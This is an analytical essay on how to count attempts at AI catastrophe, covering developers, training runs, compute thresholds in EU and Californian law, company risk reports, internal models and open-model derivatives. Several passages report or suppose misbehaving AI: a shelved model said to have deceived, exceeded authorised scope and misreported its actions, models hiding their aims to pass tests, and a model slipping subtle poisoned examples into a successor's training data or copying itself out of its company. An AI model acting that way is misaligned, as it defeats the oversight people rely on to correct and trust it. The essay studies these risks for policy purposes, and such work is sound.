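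The 40% is for everyone together, while the limit applies to each company, so the example needs a rule for combining the companies' risks. Three companies, each with a 1% risk per month, would reach a combined 42% over 18 months if their risks were independent, and 17% if they all depended on one shared cause. The first result is close to the project's 40%, though a transition longer than 18 months would raise both results.

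The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. One early sign the project mentions is that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre. A late one is that more than a billion people have died. The project recommends using early signs, though it describes them as vague, because governments may have lost the power to respond by the time the late ones appear. It also predicts that companies will press the assessors for low estimates.

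### Six companies at 5% each

Suppose a government limits each of six companies to a 5% risk over the whole period, and all six run exactly that risk. The total risk depends on how their failures are related.

| How the companies' risks are related | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent | 26.5% |
| A shared flaw accounts for 3%, and each company's own mistakes for the rest | 14.4% |
| One shared flaw accounts for all of it | 5% |
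| Only the first company to finish can cause a catastrophe | 5% |

A government that wanted a total of 5%, and believed that the risks were independent, would have to hold each company to about 0.85%.

The last two rows give the same number but have different practical consequences. If all six companies share one flaw, a researcher who discovers it at any of them can protect all six. If only the first company to finish matters, better precautions at a company that is far behind achieve little unless it catches up.

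There are reasons to expect some sharing, since companies use similar methods and copy one another. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and might also steal models. It concedes that such effects would be hard to account for in a limit on each company's own risk. If a stolen model caused the catastrophe, it is unclear whether the risk should have been counted against the company that made the model or the one that stole it.

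The way companies measure risk can make this worse. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that some companies now ask how much risk their models add beyond what their competitors' models already pose. In the example with one shared flaw, each of the six companies could truthfully say it adds no risk, because the other five would cause the catastrophe anyway, but the total risk would still be 5%. With independent risks, the sixth company adds 3.9 percentage points.

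Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how much the total risk depends on when we stop counting it. Gan, an economist, borrows an 18-month full-speed period and a 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's example and treats the United States as a single developer. A rival country then joins the race six months behind. Two independent 75% risks would give a total of 94%, but Gan's total rises only to 80% because the model assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either one finishes. Three quarters of the leader's danger falls in the last three months of its 18, and the follower never reaches that stage. If the leader's full-speed period lasts 36 months instead, the total is 87%. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

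Gan also finds that limiting one developer can raise the overall risk. When the leader alone obeys a monthly limit, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls, but it slows down most near the end. That gives the follower time to catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. A government that checked only whether its own companies met their limits would miss this.

### Which developers to count

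All these calculations need a number of developers, and there is no agreed list. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House announced on 3 December 2026 that officials had met six signers of its AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI instead of SpaceX. Both lists include Nvidia, although it is best known for making the chips that the others use.

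Earlier in the year the government used a larger number. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on classified military networks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms were producing frontier AI. If each company is limited to a 5% risk and the risks are independent, these counts give quite different total risks.

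| Developers counted | Number | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies in the AI Futures Project's example | 3 | 14.3% |
| Companies at the December meeting, from The Jerusalem Post | 6 | 26.5% |
| Companies with military agreements, from the White House | 8 | 33.7% |
| American frontier firms, from the Carnegie Endowment | 5 to 10 | 22.6% to 40.1% |

None of these rows gives the number of developers worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices and includes DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Both companies and xAI received failing grades, and Anthropic received the highest grade.

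Such differences make it doubtful that one figure can stand for every developer. If five companies each carried a 1% risk and a sixth carried 20%, the total would be 24%, but a list that omitted the sixth would give 5%. A failing grade does not show which company carries the higher risk, because a careless developer with weak models may be less dangerous than a careful one at the frontier.

Which developers to count depends on the argument. In a race where only the winner matters, the list should contain those with a realistic chance of finishing first, perhaps three. In the unilateralist's case, it should contain everyone able to build the system, including those who would finish years later. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors lack an ability only because they decided early on that using it would be a bad idea. Any list of frontier developers has a similar bias, since it leaves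 out people who thought the work too dangerous to begin. For Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, the list is open-ended because it includes groups that don't exist yet.

Mergers create another difficulty. If the six companies in the example merged and the government kept the 5% limit, the permitted risk would fall from 26.5% to 5%. Meeting the limit would reduce the danger, but the merged company might have to give up most of the training the six had planned. If it did all of that training with the same methods and precautions, the danger would be about the same as before, even though there would be only one developer.

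## One training run as one attempt: compute thresholds in law

One reason to count training runs rather than developers is that a merger can reduce the number of developers without making their training any safer. Governments that regulate advanced AI have mostly done so by setting compute thresholds. Such a law places duties on the developer of any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53.

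### Why regulators count training runs

Large training runs are rare because few organisations can afford them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found only four known models that had passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2023. Runs below California's 10^26-operation threshold are expensive too. In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Mollick, quoted by Simon Willison).

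A developer can also work out the size of a run before starting it. Suppose it has 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and it uses 40% of that capacity. The chips then perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Kumar and Manning therefore describe a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that regulators should examine more closely.

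### From a run to a regulated model

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. This total includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and later work to improve it before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not. The rules may also apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

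SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total must include the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer carries out afterwards (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025).

Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on an original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Neither step passes the threshold alone, but the finished model does, at 1.1 × 10^26. If the developer then gives the original model a different course of reinforcement learning of the same size, it has a second frontier model. The original run counts towards both models, so their totals add up to 2.2 × 10^26, although the developer performed only 1.4 × 10^26 operations.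 SB 53 thus counts models by their whole training history, which is close to counting runs but can give a larger number.

The law applies to people earlier than it applies to models. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun training one and intends to use enough computation to pass the threshold. Other parts of the law use other units:

| What SB 53 has to settle | Unit it uses |
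|---|---|
| Whether a model is a frontier model | All the computation behind that model |
| Who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| When a transparency report is due | The release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Whether a harm counts as catastrophic | A "single incident" |

### Fifty victims in a single incident

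SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

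The law therefore counts causes by model and harms by incident. One model could be involved in a thousand separate incidents with 40 victims each, or 40,000 in all, and none of the incidents would meet the definition. The law's definitions don't explain where one incident ends and another begins. If copies of a model attacked 30 hospitals on the same night and killed two people at each, the 60 deaths would be over the limit if counted as one incident, but far under it if counted as thirty.

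Neither unit is a critical attempt. A developer can usually reverse a training run of 10^26 operations by deleting the weights. Kumar and Manning report that developers had released about 30 models above the European threshold by April 2025, and humanity survived them all. An incident with 51 deaths would be terrible, but people could investigate it and change how they build AI. SB 53 relies on this kind of learning. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", where "critical" does not mean irreversible, to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

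The definition covers extinction, because it has no upper limit. But someone who estimated a 5% chance of an SB 53 catastrophe from some model might be thinking almost entirely of disasters that humanity would survive. Anyone using that 5% in an argument about extinction would first need to ask what share of such disasters would be permanent.

### How many models will pass the thresholds

A fixed threshold catches more models as developers buy more chips. Kumar and Manning forecast how many in three steps.

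First, they projected the total computation spent on AI, using a median growth rate of 4.1 times a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 (three quarters) and a historical rate of 6.3 (one quarter). Second, they assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Third, they divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the training computation. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying uncertain quantities such as the share that goes to the year's largest model.

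The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Training computation | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 (EU) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 (California) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Above 10^28 | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

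The choice of threshold greatly affects any estimate of total risk that depends on the number of models. If every model above the threshold carried an independent 1% risk, the median forecast for 2028 would imply a total risk of 81% under the European threshold and 56% under the Californian one.

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its 90% range. This is weaker support than a test on new data would be, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. They also estimated that 23 models would be above 10^25 by the end of 2024, compared with 24 in the records, but they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

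They count only released models, so they leave out runs that a developer abandons or keeps to itself. Their data come from a list of notable models that omits some obscure ones, which probably makes the medians too low. On the other hand, European rules won't apply to a model that a company trains and offers only in China.

A regulator could instead let the threshold move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but the rule makes sense only if danger depends on how a model compares with its rivals. If 10^26 operations are enough to build a dangerous model, they will still be enough after larger models appear.

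### Frontier models below the threshold

The larger problem is that a powerful model may not need a record amount of training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that these figures include post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training.

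Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so these figures are better evidence than outside estimates. One commenter in the same discussion, who had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, now thinks that several Opus models were below 10^26. Kumar and Manning's forecast depends on outsiders' estimates of training computation, so if those are often too high, its counts may include some models that fall below the thresholds.

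Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or started training, even one model above the threshold. But it would not have to publish a transparency report for the smaller model, and the law only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents that involve such models. A count of runs above 10^26 operations can therefore leave out some of the runs that matter most.

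OpenAI's models are an earlier example. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains that OpenAI focused on post-training, where extra computation brought better returns. Until researchers found new methods around September 2024, most language models had used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. A ranking by computation would have put GPT-4.5 above the newer GPT-5.

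Kaplan's article discusses another way to decide which runs need special care. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, so a lower loss usually means a stronger model. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Such a limit would cover an efficient run that a compute threshold misses. However, pre-training loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in post-training, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

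California is due to review its own definitions by 1 January 2027, under criteria set out in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour compute thresholds, since a developer can choose the amount of computation before a run but can only predict loss or capability. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats which companies to cover as a still open question, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53.

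Officials may also move away from a single test. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature on them from January. Testing during training would let regulators stop a run that looked dangerous, whatever its size.

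### Treaties that cap training runs

Some proposed treaties would forbid large training runs. A draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would ban runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold, and post-training above 10^23.

A cap of this kind is meant to make the risk of each permitted run almost zero. If it succeeds, a country could allow thousands of runs with little added risk. The remaining risk comes from runs that break the rules and from better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same computation. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^26 operations today, and the amount falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years, a developer could build it without exceeding 10^24. The institute's draft would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable.

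Kaplan's figures are a problem for such agreements. backslashN mentions Plan A, a proposal to make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computation than Plan A's designers thought, a smaller and better hidden group of chips might be enough to train one. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than the designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

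The commenter who revised the Opus estimate is less worried, because the risk depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need about 10^26 to match it. Both inputs are guesses, but they illustrate why a treaty's cap has to fall as more efficient methods are found. The size of the largest run so far may be a poor guide to where to set the cap.

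### Whether two runs are two attempts

Repeating a training run is a new attempt, and adds risk, only if chance affects whether the model is dangerous. If the run's recipe (its data, code and settings) fully determines that, repeating the run adds no risk, as with the supervolcano experiment.

Researchers can investigate this by repeating a run and changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues trained small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size, and compared these 45 runs with the five original runs. Training followed much the same course whatever the seed, although a few runs were clear outliers.

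An older experiment found more variation. McCoy, Min and Linzen, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), fine-tuned one pre-trained language model 100 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But when they tested whether the models could detect that swapping a sentence's subject and object can make it false, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

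Those 100 models behaved differently in an unfamiliar situation even though they shared all their pre-training. This matters for AI risk because an opportunity to seize power would also be unfamiliar. Two runs of the same recipe might produce models that pass every test equally well, and only one of those models might take the opportunity. Still, all these models were tiny by current standards, and none of the tests concerned dangerous behaviour. Repeating a frontier run with only the seed changed would cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so direct evidence will probably remain scarce.

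The two experiments suggest that repeated runs are only partly independent attempts. Successive runs at a real company also differ in size, data and method, which gives them more ways to turn out differently. But they may still share a basic flaw, such as a reward that encourages deception.

Extra training runs can reduce the risk. A developer that trains ten models and keeps the one that behaves best in tests will usually get a safer model than a developer that trains only one. This depends on the tests, since a model that hides its aims well could score best. The nine discarded models hardly count as critical attempts if nobody uses them, unless one does harm during training.

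### Many checkpoints from one run

Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout a run, partly so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy months of work. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that somebody could run, modify or steal. The 45 new runs in *PolyPythias* produced about 7,000 checkpoints, or roughly 150 per run.

Checkpoints make it hard to say how many models a run produces. The commenter who revised the Opus estimate thinks that two of Anthropic's 2026 releases, Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5, may be an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same pre-training run. The commenter also guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If both guesses are right, these four releases came from two pre-training runs. It is just as hard to say when a run ends if a company keeps training a model after releasing it.

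A threshold can also fall partway through a run. Under SB 53, a checkpoint saved after 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model, but a later one from the same run, saved after 1.1 × 10^26, is, even though the two might have nearly the same abilities.

Each checkpoint in a training run develops from the one before, so a flaw that appears early may persist in all the later ones. If a flaw appears late, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training from there with different data. A single run can therefore include several attempts, provided the developer notices the flaw while still in control of the model.

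## One released model as one attempt: release decisions and company risk reports

A developer may save hundreds of checkpoints, but it releases only a few models. Each release is a deliberate decision, usually made after months of tests, so a released model is a natural unit for one attempt. OpenAI counts attempts this way when it argues that developers learn from each release how to make the next one safe.

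### A series of systems

In its early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

The two views lead to different precautions. If AGI arrives in one jump, developers can only practise for it by treating weak systems as though they were far more dangerous than they are. OpenAI did this when it held back GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. If AGI arrives gradually, the best preparation for the next system is experience with the current one. OpenAI therefore releases models step by step, studies how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next model, an approach it calls iterative deployment. On this view, withholding a model makes it harder to make later models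 safe, because the developer loses a chance to learn.

The argument is strong for weak models. Users find faults that no tester thought of, the damage is limited, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI had earlier recommended gradual release for similar reasons, so that people could work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

But a gradual series of releases can still contain a critical attempt. If AI systems ever become able to do irreversible harm, one of them will be the first, even if it is only slightly more capable than the one before it. Earlier releases help developers prepare for that system only if they resemble it in relevant ways. Developers may learn little about a model that has a chance of seizing power from one that has none, a problem Yudkowsky compares to lending someone ten dollars. OpenAI accepts part of this point, describing lessons from earlier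 models and training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

Small steps between models make each one more likely to resemble the last, but a new model can be similar in most respects and very different in one. OpenAI gives an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had given some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests, designed around earlier models, had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. That is reasonable, since real use revealed the failures and the company could correct them, but it could do so only because none of them was irreversible.

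Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the 2025 post because he thought it tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That rule is tolerable when the company can correct a model's failures, but for the first model that could do irreversible harm, the evidence might be the harm itself. The post does allow for more caution, because OpenAI says it may limit a risky model to trusted users or secure settings, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model.

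### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People had expected the new model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope that users had authorised and the other on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

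Suppose a developer shelves one model and later releases a successor. A count of releases gives one attempt, because only the successor reaches the public. A count of training runs depends on how the developer makes the successor. Training it from scratch is a second attempt, but training the shelved model further to correct its faults is a revision of the first.

The difference affects the risk because a revised model can keep a flaw that a new one would not have. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and the developer's tests catch a flawed model 80% of the time, independently for each version, and always pass a safe one.

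| What the developer does when a model fails | Chance of releasing a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Gives up | 2.0% |
| Trains unrelated new models until one passes | 2.2% |
| Revises the same model up to four times, without removing the flaw | 6.7% |
| Revises the same model until it passes, without removing the flaw | 10% |

In the last row, the risk is the same as if the developer had never tested, because a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing each time and so will pass eventually. The risk is much lower in the first two rows because the developer abandons any flawed model it catches. Revision is also safe if it removes the flaw itself and not just the behaviour that the tests detect. Whether the developer found the cause of the failures therefore matters more than whether a shelved model and its successor count as one attempt or two.

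Passing the tests would not prove that the cause was gone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the earlier release, notes that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A single release can involve several decisions. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying customers in the following days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A developer that releases a model in stages can stop if early users find a serious fault. This makes the attempt easier to correct, provided the model can't do irreversible harm while only the first group has access.

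### What Anthropic's ratings apply to

Anthropic has published several assessments of catastrophic risk since October 2025. It rates the risk in words such as "very low" rather than as a probability. What the rating covers has changed from one assessment to the next.

| Assessment | What the rating applies to | Models at the centre of the analysis | Misalignment or sabotage rating |
|---|---|---|---|
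| Pilot report, October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | The company's activities as a whole | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| Update, April 2026 | One model, mainly in internal use | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | The company's models as of 15 July | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

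In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They focused on Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing, and discussed later models only briefly. According to Anthropic (2025), most of their evidence ran up to 20 August, so the risk rating was about two months old when the report came out. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report before publication and agreed with the assessed level of risk, but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

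When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, because it was finding it harder to rule out that new models could automate much of its research. It published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, a new version of its safety policy introduced company-wide reports.

In the first of these, the February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed all its models, including those that it ran only internally. It gave four ratings:

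- very low but not negligible for sabotage by AI models
- very low for automated research and development
- very low but not negligible for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons
- low, with substantial uncertainty, for help with new kinds of these weapons

The analysis still concentrated on Opus 4.6. This makes sense when the most capable and most heavily used model poses most of the risk, which isn't always the case. When assessing risks from known kinds of weapons, Anthropic also examined the weaker Sonnet 4, because it was the most capable model with only the company's lighter protections.

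METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes Anthropic's conclusion as covering Opus 4.6 and any less capable Claude model. The unit was therefore all Claude models up to Opus 4.6's level of capability, and a stronger model would need a new argument. METR also noted that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative.

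The sabotage rating concerns sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, rather than the chance that a model causes one directly. Anthropic gives the example of an increase of half or more, which would raise a 10% chance of catastrophe to at least 15%. Releasing the model can still be a critical attempt of a kind if nobody can undo the increase. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed.

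In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) again assessed a single model, Mythos Preview. Only a small group of customers had access, so Anthropic excluded risks from outside use. Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far but still rated it riskier than earlier ones, because it was much more capable and worked more autonomously. A developer can therefore learn from every release and still face growing risk if capabilities improve faster than safety.

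The April update also shows how OpenAI's condition can weaken in practice. Anthropic usually treats earlier models' good record as evidence about the next model. It gave that evidence less weight for Mythos Preview because the increase in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the increases between previous releases. It also warned that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so its findings might not apply to a similar later model.

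Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating to reflect its uncertainty after AI models had behaved unexpectedly in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept the new rating for later releases, and gave it to Fable 5.1 for the same reason. A reader who compared the ratings of two releases might conclude that the newer model was more dangerous, when Anthropic had mainly become less sure of its assessment.

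Anthropic also raised one of its February risk ratings from very low to low. Its filters against biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, during which about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The company raised the rating even though it found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations it reviewed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, places the revision in the category of known weapons. The models had not changed. The danger lay in how the company had been running them, so tests of each model before release would have missed it.

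The ratings are words, so what they imply depends heavily on their scope. Suppose "very low" meant 0.1%. If it applied to each of six models with independent risks, the company's total would be about 0.6%, compared with 0.1% if it applied to the company as a whole. Anthropic also stated in April that its rating would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If there were six such developers with independent risks and the industry total were 0.1%, each developer's risk would be less than 0.02%.

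### Models that only the company uses

The August report covered a model Anthropic calls Model 2 and has no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and tests such exploratory models (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). But Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding and generating data. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of capability, it was only about a month's progress ahead.

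A count of released models leaves out Model 2, although its role inside the company may make it more dangerous than many released models. In its scaling policy, Anthropic expects sabotage risk to be most relevant in the near term for systems that major AI companies use extensively internally. Such a system might influence the training of its successors and tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe.

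The April update describes how this could happen. Developers use models to write training data for later models, and a misaligned model could slip in examples that made its successor behave badly in certain situations. It would need to add enough examples to change the successor while keeping them few and subtle enough to escape notice. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to try this or to succeed. If a model did succeed, several later releases could share a flaw from a model the public had never used. The risks of those releases would then not be independent, and withholding the original model from release would not have prevented the damage.

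Internal use also usually comes before release. Anthropic deployed both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview within the company before giving them to customers, so it had already taken some of the risk before their release. Suppose a company trains five models and releases three. Each model carries a 0.9% risk from internal use, and each release adds 0.1%. If all these risks are independent, the total is 4.7%. Counting only the three released models, at about 1% each, gives 3.0%. If the company had released none of the five, this method would give zero, although the risk from internal use would still be 4.4%.

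Companies have started to treat internal use of their models as a risk in itself. In August 2026, a month before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Outsiders have less chance to examine models at this stage. Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, and Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A trust that oversees the company can ask for an outside review of its risk reports, but had not done so for this one. thezvi thinks the trust should at least ask for one next time, and sees no reason to assume that the harm would be limited if Model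 2 copied itself out of the company. Anthropic had argued in April that an escape by Mythos Preview would be unlikely to lead to major or irreversible harm. Even if that was right for Mythos Preview, it may not hold for a more capable model.

Counting releases can also make the total too high, by splitting one model into several. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one new model. It made Fable 5 for general use and gave it extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology. It makes sense to count the two separately if the danger is that a user gets help with a weapon, because their safeguards differ. But if the danger is that training gave the model a harmful goal, both configurations would probably have it.

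Similarly, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that Anthropic judged the model's alignment risk partly by comparison with Fable 5. Such comparisons save work, but a mistake about one model can then lead to mistakes about the next.

Suppose that four versions of a model share a single possible flaw, which has a 1% chance of existing and would cause a catastrophe if it did. The total risk is 1%, but someone who treated the versions as independent attempts would get 3.9%. This overestimate might partly offset the omission of internal models, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. To avoid both, a company would have to disclose every model it runs, including those it never releases, and which of them share the same training.

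## One fine-tune as one attempt: modified copies of open models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, train it further and upload the result, so the company can't control how many versions exist. If each modified copy is a separate attempt, one developer's releases can lead to more than a hundred thousand attempts.

### One family, counted several ways

Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more derivatives (modified versions) than any other open family. Most of the public ones are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that it had released more than 460 Qwen models and that people had made over 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a report published a day earlier. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that Alibaba also runs its own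 platform, which may explain part of the gap.

Few uploaded models get much use. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same report, 85.6% of models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of downloads. The last two rows of the table assume that Qwen derivatives follow this pattern. The right-hand column gives the total risk if each unit carried an independent one-in-a-million risk.

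| What counts as one attempt | Number | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Qwen family | 1 | 0.0001% |
| An official Qwen model | 460 | 0.05% |
| A derivative, by Alibaba's count | 300,000 | 26% |
| A derivative on Hugging Face | 151,448 | 14% |
| A derivative with at least 200 downloads | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| A derivative in the most downloaded 1.5% | about 2,300 | 0.2% |

The figure of 22,000 is uncertain because it is hard to reconcile with another count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on Hugging Face (45%) had at least 200 downloads. If the same share applied to Qwen derivatives, about 69,000 of them would have reached that threshold. The paper counted at most one download per user per day, which should have made its share lower than Hugging Face's, but its share was three times as high.

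Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, point out that a company may download a model once and then run it on a huge scale, while automated software downloads some small models repeatedly. Nobody outside a company can count the fine-tunes it doesn't release.

### How researchers trace derivatives

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can add a tag that names its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to build family trees from data on 1.86 million models. One tree starts with a Granite 3.1 model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has 18 direct children. Five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

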